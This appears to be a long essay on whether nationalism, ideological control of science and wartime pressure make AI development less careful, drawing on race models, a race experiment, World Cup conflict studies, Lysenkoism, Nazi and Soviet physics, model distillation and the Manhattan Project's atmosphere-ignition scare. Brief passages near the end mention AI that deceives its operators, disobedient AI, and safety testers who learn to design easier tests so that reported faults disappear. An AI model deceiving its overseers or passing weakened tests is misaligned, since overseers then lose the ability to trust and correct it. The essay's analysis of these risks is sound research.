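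Restraint becomes harder in their model if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A nationalist government that made its AI research secret could have the same effect. The closest thing to hostility in the model is the rate at which one firm's progress reduces the other's profits. A higher rate makes racing less profitable for both firms, so they may have more to gain from a truce. But these firms care only about their own profits, whereas governments under pressure from a nationalist public might refuse a truce that was good for both countries.

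### People in an AI race

Few researchers have tested such models on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

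The researchers set the highest possible risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They expected people to play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. A separate measure of the players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Many players chose Unsafe even when the risk could reach 90 per cent.

Players did respond to their opponents, and were substantially more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect of being ahead was statistically significant only with some choices of control variables. The researchers had not planned either analysis before collecting the data, so another experiment would need to confirm the results.

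The players copied each other's recklessness even though nothing in the game gave them a reason to hate each other. This supports the view that competition can make people careless without ideology. The researchers didn't vary hostility, so the experiment can't show whether it would have made the players more reckless. Also, unlike in an AI race, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. The experiment still raises a doubt about the model by Roussel and colleagues. If people hardly distinguish between a 60 and a 90 per cent risk to themselves, they may not slow down much when somebody convinces them that losing control of AI would be twice as bad as they thought.

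### What football can show about nationalism

Even if countries with strong nationalist movements start more conflicts, that doesn't prove nationalism is the cause, because governments often stir up national feeling when they already expect a war. A better test would compare countries that experienced a burst of nationalism at random with countries that didn't.

The political scientist Andrew Bertoli found something close to this in the football World Cup, which often produces a surge of national feeling in participating countries. Most countries have to qualify through a series of matches, and a lucky goal can decide the outcome for those near the cut-off. Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017) describes how Bertoli compared countries that had just qualified with countries that had just missed out between 1958 and 2010, using the 142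 that were within two points of the cut-off. The two groups had similar politics, economies and populations, and had started similar numbers of military disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another.

Countries that qualified for the World Cup started many more disputes afterwards than countries that did not. The difference came from countries where football is the favourite sport. Countries where it isn't, such as the United States, showed no apparent change, as we should expect if national feeling was the cause. Good Authority's *Playing World Cup Soccer Breeds Nationalistic Aggression* (2013) summarised an earlier version of the study, which covered tournaments only up to 1998 and reached the same conclusion.

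Bertoli also looked at countries that played each other at the tournament. Nine pairs had at least one dispute beforehand and 14 did afterwards, while total disputes rose from nine to 21. This evidence is weaker because it depends on five extra pairs and lacks the near-random comparison that makes the qualification study persuasive. A later study found a similar effect on trade. According to Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018), playing each other at the World Cup made two countries 12 per cent more likely to see their trade fall, and 17 per cent more likely if football was the most popular sport in both.

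The qualification study is a serious problem for the view that only power matters between states. Qualifying for a football tournament doesn't change a country's military strength or borders, yet it seems to have made some countries more aggressive. But many of these disputes may have been no more than threats, and the excitement of a World Cup soon passes. A mass movement has leaders, a doctrine and years to work in, so its effect might be much larger. The effect could also be different in kind, because a movement, unlike a World Cup team, chooses its opponents.

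National pride can apparently bring citizens together as well as set them against outsiders. In IE University's *Politics on the Podium*, Bertoli describes research on the African Cup of Nations which found that important victories reduced civil conflict and made people more likely to trust compatriots from other ethnic groups. Another study of African football found that winning strengthened bonds within the nation but worsened attitudes to refugees.

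### Two centuries of wars

Schrock-Jacobson (2012), in *The Violent Consequences of the Nation*, used data on states from 1816 to 1997 and found that nationalism significantly increased the probability that a state would start a war. Some kinds of nationalism had more effect than others. The study suggests that nationalist campaigns provoke the countries they name as enemies, and those countries' allies. The campaigns may also distort a government's judgement of its chances, create groups at home that benefit from war, and help the government silence opponents. Politicians may also compete to sound the most patriotic.

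Several of these could operate in an AI race without a war. Politicians could compete over who would remove more safety rules to beat China, and officials who misjudged a rival's progress could rush for no reason. But the statistical result is about starting wars, and unlike Bertoli's study, it isn't based on chance differences between countries, so it could reflect other things that warlike states have in common besides nationalism.

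An article published by Oxford University Press notes that there were fewer wars between states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the age of nationalism, than before, and that many nationalist movements have been pragmatic and conservative. Nationalism therefore can't be so powerful a cause of war that it outweighs everything else. But the decline in wars doesn't show that nationalism made states peaceful, since trade, industry and eventually nuclear weapons changed over the same period.

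The severity of wars may be a more important measure than their number, because one war between great powers would matter more for AI than a dozen border clashes. *Testing Clausewitz*, a study of war severity by Cederman, Warren and Sornette, argues that the mass nationalism that followed the French Revolution transformed the way states fought. A government that has called up the whole nation finds it harder to stop fighting than a king with a small professional army, who could lose a province and make peace.

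Whether nationalism makes a country hostile to its rivals also depends on the movement's aims. States whose dominant ethnic group had kin abroad tended to expand, according to a Cambridge University Press book on nationalism and borders. China's claim to Taiwan fits this pattern better than anything in American politics. Other nationalist movements are mainly concerned with who rules at home. Juon and Cederman argue in *Dominant Nationalism and Civil War* that movements which demand political dominance for one group make civil war more likely, partly because they exclude other groups from power. Such a movement might disrupt a country's AI laboratories without making the country more hostile to foreign rivals.

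Even strong hostility does not always turn an arms race into a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Susan Sample, which found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but those between bitter rivals or involving nuclear build-ups were not. An AI race between the United States and China would be between nuclear powers, so a surge of nationalism might lead to careless development sooner than to fighting.

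### Revolutionary leaders

A movement that takes over a state also changes who leads it. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) gives two reasons to expect revolutionary governments to be more aggressive. First, people who dislike risk seldom lead successful revolutions, and those who win power by force tend to keep using it and know how to mobilise a population for violence. Second, revolutions destroy the institutions that might have restrained a new leader.

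Colgan tested a narrower version of this idea on data from 1945 to 2001. States that depended heavily on oil exports started military disputes at almost twice the rate of other states. Oil by itself had little or no effect, but states that combined it with a revolutionary government were more than three times as likely as others to start a dispute. For example, Libya and Kuwait were similar in population, oil and weaponry, but Libya under Muammar Qadhafi repeatedly invaded Chad, while Kuwait was far less aggressive.

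Oil matters in this theory because it gives a leader money that doesn't depend on the public's consent. Saddam Hussein fought Iran for eight years and gained little, then invaded Kuwait and lost, but he stayed in power until a foreign army removed him. AI might have a similar effect for a revolutionary government. If the state controlled AI systems that produced much of the country's wealth, its leader would depend less on taxpayers and could survive serious mistakes. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that a movement in control of advanced AI could be more dangerous than the record of ordinary revolutions implies.

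The institutions that a revolution leaves behind also affect the risk of conflict. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, found that revolutions were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict if they ended in a personal dictatorship, in which no institution can restrain or punish the leader. On this evidence, a movement that left a strong party or parliament in place would worry its neighbours less than one that gave all power to one man. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, add that the upheaval has effects separate from the new leader's, because it disrupts established relationships and leaves everyone unsure what to expect. During an AI race, that uncertainty could lead a rival to assume the worst before the new government had done anything.

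### Deals that make people angrier

If hostility makes states careless, a country might offer its rival chips, money or a share of the profits from AI in return for slower development. Experiments on sacred values suggest that such an offer could backfire badly once a mass movement is involved.

In a 2007 study, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and three colleagues asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required their side to give up something many of them considered sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added material benefits for their side. Among participants who regarded the issue as sacred, these benefits increased violent opposition to the deal. Their opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic sacrifice over one of its own sacred values.

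People in these experiments responded to hypothetical offers, and governments sometimes accept deals that their most committed supporters hate. Most Americans and Chinese probably don't regard leadership in AI as sacred. But if a movement persuaded them that it was, the prize-sharing that Tan recommends could look like a bribe for betraying the nation. Publicly acknowledging the other country's status would cost less and might then achieve more than offering money.

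### Connecting nationalism to AI safety

None of these studies tests the whole chain from nationalism to developers' effort on AI safety. Bertoli measured military disputes, Schrock-Jacobson measured wars, and the level of enmity in the race models is an assumption.

In the models, the effect of a rise in enmity depends heavily on how much enmity there already is. Suppose μ is 0.5, as before, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If enmity between the United States and China is now 0.25 and a nationalist movement raises it to 0.5, the risk of disaster goes from zero to 50 per cent. If enmity is already 0.9 and the movement raises it to 1, the risk goes from 72 to 75 per cent. The evidence on football, wars and revolutions is consistent with both cases, and nobody has a good way to measure which is closer to the truth.

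It is also unclear whose hostility matters. Mostly executives and engineers decide how long to test an AI system, and many of them work with foreign colleagues and may not share the public's feelings. A movement could still influence them through the government that regulates and funds them, or by making it embarrassing to argue for delay. But engineers who fear a disaster might work harder on safety if they see that politicians have stopped thinking about it.

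To test part of the chain, researchers could run the race designed by Fernández Domingos and Han with American and Chinese players, tell only some of them where their opponent came from, and make a setback hurt both sides. If players took more risks against a foreigner, and the most nationalistic players took the most risks, that would be direct evidence that hostility makes people careless. A survey could also describe AI as a race with China to half its respondents and test whether that description weakens support for safety rules. Both studies would replace assumed numbers with measured ones, but neither would show what a government or a laboratory would do under pressure.

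## Does ideological control of science slow dangerous technology?

A movement that makes a country more hostile may also make it worse at science, and so less likely to build transformative AI first. Stalin's government put a crank in charge of Soviet genetics, and Hitler's drove out many of Germany's leading scientists. Yet the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and Nazi Germany built the first long-range ballistic missile.

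### How party backing replaced testing

In the 1920s Soviet geneticists were among the best in the world. Their leader, Nikolai Vavilov, travelled to about fifty countries to collect seeds for breeding better crops. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, offered a quicker method called vernalisation, which involved chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. He claimed that this would greatly increase yields. He also believed that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false.

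Chilling the seeds of winter crops, known as vernalisation, makes the crops ripen sooner. Scientists in several countries had studied the effect before Lysenko, but none had found that it increased yields. In 1929 four leading Soviet specialists called the technique promising and advised thorough testing before farmers adopted it. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), the authorities ignored this advice and ordered its immediate use in 1931. By 1935 vernalisation had proved too laborious to be practical, and it was sometimes harmful because the treated seeds germinated less well. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

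Lysenko's promises suited officials who needed food quickly. He said he could produce new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists said they could do it in four or five. Whenever a method failed, he made a new promise and accused his critics of obstruction, so it became dangerous to ask for a proper trial. Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the Soviet agricultural academy. Lysenko became its president in 1938.

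The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Borinskaya and colleagues think that a complaint from Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent prompted the arrest. The KGB searched its files in 1964 and reported that Lysenko was not responsible, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, still supported Lysenko then, so the report may be unreliable. In any case, Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics.

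Biologists continued to teach genetics and criticise Lysenko until August 1948, when about 700 people attended a session of the academy that Lysenko had organised. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's speech beforehand. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which made his theory official doctrine. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused, and it took him ten years to return to science. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or their rank. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Genetics returned to the curriculum only after Khrushchev fell in 1964.

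A movement can cripple a science for a long time, but this doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Genetics can be dangerous because it allows people to engineer more harmful germs, and Lysenko's rule left the Soviet Union far behind in the skills this requires. But the delay did not lead to restraint. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the Soviet leadership that modern genetics had military uses, and the government built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty it had just signed. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax, killing more than sixty people, and the government falsely blamed contaminated meat. Secrecy explains that lie better than Lysenkoism does, but the history suggests that suppressing a science does not reliably stop a state from later using it to build weapons.

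### The harm that collectivisation did

About six million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933, when Lysenko was only beginning his rise, so the dates do not fit the common claim that he caused the Soviet famines. The government had forced peasants onto collective farms and seized their grain, and droughts made matters worse. The famine helped Lysenko, because the agriculture minister responded to it by telling Vavilov to fully assist Lysenko's work.

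Something similar happened after the Second World War, when another famine killed about two million people and Stalin needed someone to blame. Lysenko promised to develop a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 or 800, but he never came close. The country lost years of plant breeding to his doctrine, which also gave the government a reason to blame scientists for the effects of its own policies. The damage would have been worse if everyone had obeyed him. The breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko, for example, developed a productive, disease-resistant wheat by genetic methods and then told the 1948 session that he had used Lysenko's.

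Lysenko's ideas also reached China. He denied that plants of the same species compete, which implied that farmers could sow them much closer together. Mao made close planting and very deep ploughing official policy in 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, even though China had formally rehabilitated genetics two years earlier. The crowded seedlings competed for light and nutrients, and many died.

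But close planting was probably not the main cause of the famine. The government moved millions of farm workers into steelmaking and other projects, and took too much grain from the villages because local officials had exaggerated their harvests. In a 2005 study, the economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang attributed about a third of the fall in grain output to the diversion of labour and other resources, and more than a quarter to excessive grain collection, which left peasants too hungry to work. Bad weather and all other causes, including Lysenko's methods, would account for the rest.

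For AI, the false harvest reports may be the more useful warning, because officials didn't need a false theory of biology to write them. A government could accept everything its AI researchers know about machine learning and still receive invented safety results if people who report failures lose their jobs.

### The fight over "German physics"

In Germany, the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark tried to do to physics what Lysenko did to genetics. They dismissed Einstein's theory of relativity and much of quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and wanted German universities to teach an "Aryan" physics based on experiment and common sense. Their main target in the 1930s was Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, who was not Jewish, and they campaigned against his appointment to a professorship in Munich.

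According to Moment's *The Failure of Aryan Physics* (2024), Heisenberg's mother knew the mother of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and Heisenberg used the two women to deliver a letter. In it he asked whether the government shared Stark's opinion of him, and said he would resign if it did. In a popular version of the story, his mother instead telephoned Himmler's mother and asked her to tell the SS to leave her son alone. The SS investigated Heisenberg and cleared him. He never got the post in Munich, but Himmler gave him important positions in Berlin.

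Heisenberg's allies eventually defeated Aryan physics, the doctrine of Lenard and Stark, by arguing that someone else would have discovered relativity if Einstein had not. This argument let Nazis use the theory while still hating Einstein. As a result, Aryan physics did much less damage to German research than Lysenko's doctrine did to Soviet genetics.

The Nazi government damaged science far more by deciding who could work. On 7 April 1933, 67 days after taking power, it ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university staff. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 chemists, about 17 per cent of the field.

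In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) compared how these dismissals and the Allied bombing of universities affected scientific output. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far departments typically are from the average). Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still reduced their output decades later.

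Another of Waldinger's studies, *Peer effects in science* (2012), found no sign that losing even excellent colleagues made the scientists who remained less productive. The lasting decline came mainly from weaker hiring, and doctoral students also did worse. Waldinger's results suggest that German science as a whole declined rather than collapsed, although Göttingen did lose many of its best mathematicians. In a famous story, a Nazi minister asks the mathematician David Hilbert whether mathematics at Göttingen has suffered without the Jews, and Hilbert replies that it no longer exists. His exact words vary from one telling to the next.

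Much of the scientific expertise Germany lost went to its future enemies. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) studied chemistry, where patents are a good measure of invention. It compared 60 areas of technology in which Jewish émigrés from Germany and Austria held American patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' areas compared with the others.

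That figure would be misleading if the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to boom anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have been planning for the American market. The second estimate was an increase of 71 per cent. The émigrés attracted new people to their fields, most of whom had never held a patent in any of the 166 areas, but did not make established American inventors more productive.

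The effect is striking because only 26 of the dismissed chemists worked in the United States, and American employers did not always welcome them. DuPont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, reportedly because he looked too Jewish. The study leaves out physicists because much of their work was secret and they rarely patented it.

### Did the Nazis throw away the bomb?

The most famous example used to argue that ideological control holds back science is Nazi Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb, which many people attribute to its rejection of "Jewish physics". German chemists published the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and the German army had a uranium project running by that autumn. Six years later, Germany still did not have a working reactor.

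Taken literally, this is wrong, because German nuclear scientists used relativity and quantum mechanics throughout the war. Historians who have studied the project mostly stress money and timing. Until late 1941, the German leadership expected to win quickly with ordinary weapons. The army asked its scientists when they could deliver a nuclear bomb only after the war in the east stalled. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon. The army therefore kept the research at laboratory scale, according to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, while the government spent about as much on rockets as the Americans spent on the atomic bomb. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) likewise concludes that Germany gave up on building a bomb because it would cost too much and come too late. In June 1942 Heisenberg met Albert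 Speer, the armaments minister, and came away with what *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* calls "a modest funding".

Two other explanations are popular but weakly supported. One is that the physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly, which led his colleagues to build their reactors around scarce heavy water instead. PBS calls this a myth, because the Germans chose heavy water when a plant in occupied Norway seemed able to supply it cheaply. The other is that Heisenberg quietly held the project back for moral reasons. German scientists began putting that story together in August 1945 at Farm Hall, the English country house where the Allies were holding them, just after they learned about Hiroshima. The German case therefore gives little reason to rely on secret resistance to restrain a future AI project.

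Ideology did matter, though less directly. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who thought the Germans overestimated the difficulty of building a bomb because they never carefully calculated how much material it would need. The historian Mark Walker argues that nobody in Britain or America fully understood bomb physics by mid-1942 either. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, disagrees and points to Allied reports from 1940 and 1941 that had already covered critical mass, triggering and practical engineering.

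Peierls and Otto Frisch, both Jewish refugees from the Nazis, wrote the earliest of those reports in Birmingham in March 1940. If they had still been able to work in Germany, the German army might have had a serious estimate nearly two years before it made its decision.

Even with that estimate, Germany would still have needed the factories. Britain had Frisch and Peierls and no Nazi doctrine, but it could not build a bomb alone during the war, so its scientists joined the American project. That project employed more than 100,000 people in a country that was not being bombed. Reed thinks that politics, ideology and personal feuds ruined what could have been a technically better German programme, though the chance of a bomb was always remote, and that seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Without antisemitism, Germany would probably have had better reactor research in 1945 but still no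 bomb.

Antisemitism had a larger effect on the American bomb program than on the German one. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe all left Germany and later worked on the Manhattan Project, which Szilard had helped to start because he feared a German bomb. Nazi policy therefore slowed the development of nuclear weapons in the country least fit to have them, but it may have hastened the first nuclear weapons. If an ideological government drove out its AI researchers today, they would probably continue building AI elsewhere.

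### Physics under Stalin

Soviet physics escaped the fate of genetics and became a protected field. After the 1948 session on genetics, Soviet ideologists prepared a similar conference for March 1949 to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", for supposedly denying the material world. The organisers invited 600 physicists, according to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, but the conference never took place.

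In the usual story, Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the nuclear project for Stalin, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, about purging these theories. Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on them, Beria told Stalin, and Stalin cancelled the conference. In some versions, Stalin adds that they can always shoot the physicists later. In a post on a physics mailing list, Ludwik Kowalski quotes a Russian physicist who heard the main story from Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy. The story therefore rests on the memory of Golovin, who may not have been in the room, and the evidence for the line about shooting the physicists is even weaker.

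Records of meetings at physics institutes suggest a less dramatic account, in which the accusers were poor philosophers who soon stopped attacking idealism and began accusing physicists of bowing to foreign science. The party leadership, careful not to harm research, supported only this second charge. Eminent physicists asked political patrons for protection, and the cancellation may have come out of a bargain between them. This could be true even if Kurchatov did speak to Beria. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) also connects the defence of Soviet physics to nuclear weapons, but over three decades rather than through a single conversation.

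The historian Pechenkin finds that the ideological campaigns did little damage to research in physics and chemistry compared with biology, but that they encouraged conformity and narrowed what people chose to study.

Scientists in the enclave also helped people outside it. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's control of biology. The signatories included leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could hardly ignore. Over the next two years, physics institutes set up laboratories where geneticists could work. This help came only after Stalin's death, but it shows that people a regime needs can sometimes challenge it on subjects outside their own work.

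### Cybernetics and the Chinese bomb

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, is an ancestor of AI. In the early 1950s Soviet writers condemned it as a capitalist pseudoscience. Soviet engineers were building computers at the time because designers of bombs and missiles needed the calculations, but the engineers avoided the word "cybernetics." After Stalin died, military and academic mathematicians defended cybernetics in print, and by 1961 official publications were promoting it as a tool for building communism.

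The Soviet Union dropped its doctrine against cybernetics within a decade. Soviet computing still fell behind, but a planned economy and poor electronics factories probably had more to do with that than the attack on cybernetics.

China is a harder test because its government turned against educated people in general. After the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, universities closed, Red Guards attacked professors, and a group in Beijing campaigned against relativity. China still tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic test. Senior leaders, especially Prime Minister Zhou Enlai, tried to shield the weapons scientists from the violence.

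Efforts to protect weapons scientists didn't always succeed. In 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading expert on missile materials. Protection also didn't make every weapons scientist defend the evidence. In 1958 Qian Xuesen, who led China's missile work, published a calculation suggesting that sunlight could support grain harvests many times larger than farmers were getting, which lent scientific authority to the Great Leap Forward's unrealistic harvest claims.

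These cases suggest why rulers protected physics and sacrificed biology. The result of a bomb test is hard to dispute, while a poor harvest has many possible causes, so Lysenko could blame saboteurs. Rulers also feared falling behind rivals in weapons more than in farming. But they still chose which sciences to protect, and Stalin sacrificed genetics during a food crisis that genetics could have helped to relieve.

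### When scientists stop reading each other

A movement can also damage knowledge without telling scientists what to think. Nationalism, for example, can cut them off from foreign research. This happened in 1914, when the First World War split the scientific world into an Allied camp and a German-led one. Many scientists took up their countries' causes, especially in Germany. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies.

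*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the effects using the publications of university scientists around the world. Scientists' citations to the other camp's recent work fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations to work from their own country. They continued to cite the other camp's pre-war papers as before, which suggests that they didn't know about the new ones, not that they were refusing to credit the enemy.

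Losing this knowledge made them less productive. Before the war, American biochemists had relied heavily on work from the German camp, while American biologists had relied more on American work. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. In general, scientists who had depended on the other camp's best research produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and fewer new ideas that later appeared in patents. The most productive scientists lost by far the most. The results held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for how hard the war hit each country, and when they excluded chemists, who did most of the weapons work.

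That exception matters because the war that slowed basic science also drew some of the best scientists into weapons research. Fritz Haber's poison gas unit in Germany included seven other men who had won or would win Nobel Prizes, and Victor Grignard, who had won one in 1912, led the French equivalent. A split between nations can therefore slow discovery overall while speeding up a particular dangerous technology.

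A similar split between American and Chinese AI researchers would probably do less harm than the one in 1914, because researchers can now read foreign papers online within hours. But it could still do harm if governments made the most important results secret. It might especially harm safety research, because a laboratory that discovers a new way for AI to deceive its operators can protect everyone by publishing the finding.

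### Would the penalty reach AI?

AI has most of the features that led rulers to protect physics. It promises military and economic power, governments fear falling behind in it, and leaders can see for themselves whether a system writes working code or guides a drone. A movement that captured the United States or China would have strong reasons to leave that country's best AI laboratories alone.

But a language model, unlike a bomb, can talk about politics. Nazis objected to relativity because Einstein, who was Jewish, had discovered it, whereas a chatbot that answers questions about history accurately might offend a government every day. A regime might therefore want to interfere with the model itself, even while protecting the mathematics behind it. Governments already regulate what some models may say, though it is unclear how much these rules reduce a model's usefulness for tasks such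 as chip design.

Losing researchers is probably the greater weakness. Waldinger found that departments recovered from lost buildings but not from lost scientists, and a movement that hates foreigners or minorities could drive away many AI researchers. His result may not fully apply to AI, because frontier AI depends on vast numbers of chips in a way that 1930s chemistry did not depend on its laboratories, and AI systems can now do some of the research. Losing researchers might therefore harm a state with enough chips and capable models less than it harmed Germany.

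An ideological regime could also copy foreign AI models, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the Chinese had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor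 among several.

The dispute suggests that a state suffering an epistemic penalty might limit it by copying. It isn't evidence that China suffers one, since a shortage of advanced chips would also give companies a reason to copy. To use invented numbers, if the leading country's AI improves by 12 points a year and doctrine holds another country's own research to 5, the second country is 28 points behind after four years. But if it can copy everything more than eight months old, it is never more than 8 points behind, however bad its own research.

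A country that only copies technology cannot take the lead. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing after it decided in the late 1960s to base its main computers on IBM's designs. The leader can also restrict access to its technology, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends information security and control over computing power to keep transformative AI away from fanatics. A developer that copies a model's abilities by training on its answers may also know little about why the copy sometimes fails, because those answers do not include the original developer's failed tests. A fanatical state that relied on copying might therefore be only slightly less capable than the leader but much less able to control its AI.

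### Protecting capability without safety

A regime might protect AI capabilities research but neglect safety research. Kurchatov could defend quantum mechanics because Stalin wanted the atomic bomb, whereas safety researchers often find reasons to delay a system. If the system then causes no disaster, nobody can be sure the delay was necessary, and the researchers look obstructive, like the Soviet agronomists who wanted to test vernalisation while people were hungry.

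Secrecy made Soviet nuclear reactors more dangerous, even though the field was protected from ideological interference. In 1983, engineers testing a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, discovered that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers promised to correct the fault but had not done so by April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. Soviet physicists understood the problem, and Marxist doctrine had no bearing on it, but the industry was secretive and reactor operators did not know how dangerous the fault was.

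Democracies have done similar things. The American plant at Hanford, which made plutonium for bombs, released radioactive material into the air and the Columbia River, and the government concealed the extent of the releases for decades. So a country may not need an ideological movement to advance a dangerous technology while neglecting its safety. But a movement might make the neglect worse by removing the outside critics who could eventually expose it.

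The strongest reason for doubt is that a government that punishes dissent would be unlikely to tolerate disobedient AI. It might spend heavily on making AI follow orders, which would probably reduce the danger of losing control. But researchers can't make a system reliably obedient unless they can report when it disobeys. If the leader has already announced that the nation's AI is loyal, reporting a test that shows otherwise becomes politically dangerous, and the people who run the tests may learn to design easier ones.

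Nobody has yet compared how political pressure affects AI safety research and research that makes models more capable. Someone could follow laboratories through a change of government and record whether safety staff left faster than other researchers, whether they published fewer unfavourable results, and how often their objections delayed a release. If a laboratory's models kept improving while its reports of faults became rare, its safety research might have succeeded, or its staff might have become afraid to report faults. Finding out what happened to the last few people who reported one would help distinguish between these explanations.

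## What total war does to caution

In 1942, when a Manhattan Project scientist suggested that a single bomb might kill everyone on Earth, his colleagues took the time to check. They did so even though the project's leaders had strong reasons to ignore bad news. The leaders believed they were racing Nazi Germany, and they forbade their scientists to discuss the work with outsiders.

### Would the air burn?

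That summer J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered about eight physicists in Berkeley to discuss bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, wondered whether an atomic explosion would be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the fire could spread around the world. Hans Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, which Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints in full. Oppenheimer went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile estimated how often two nitrogen nuclei would react, found it "incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller.

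Air can burn in this way only if fusion heats it faster than it cools. Very hot air cools mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. The fullest surviving calculation, a 1946 report known as LA-602, compares the two rates. Teller and his two co-authors deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. They still found that air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where the rate of loss was only 1.6 times the rate of gain.

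No bomb could have heated the air close to that temperature. Bethe (1946) put the air around an atomic explosion at about a million degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air to the dangerous temperature would take about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear fuel, burned completely, by the figures in LA-602. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

The physicists were right, but they were less sure than one would think from these numbers. LA-602 appeared a year after Trinity, the first test, and still called for more work because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence poor. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. James Conant, one of the project's senior overseers, saw the light from Trinity last longer than he expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught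 fire.

### Compton's number

Compton discussed the scare with the writer Pearl Buck, who published an article about it in 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was less than three in a million. Horgan puts the figure at one in three million, but other accounts agree with Nautilus. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

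Bethe rejected the number, saying that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all of igniting the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* likewise says that a nuclear bomb cannot create the necessary conditions. Bethe's account is more convincing as physics, because LA-602 gives a ratio of cooling to heating, and a probability could only express how much someone trusted the calculation. But Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. If so, Compton, who was responsible for the decision, may have had no agreed limit on the risk and no way to judge it except his colleagues' word.

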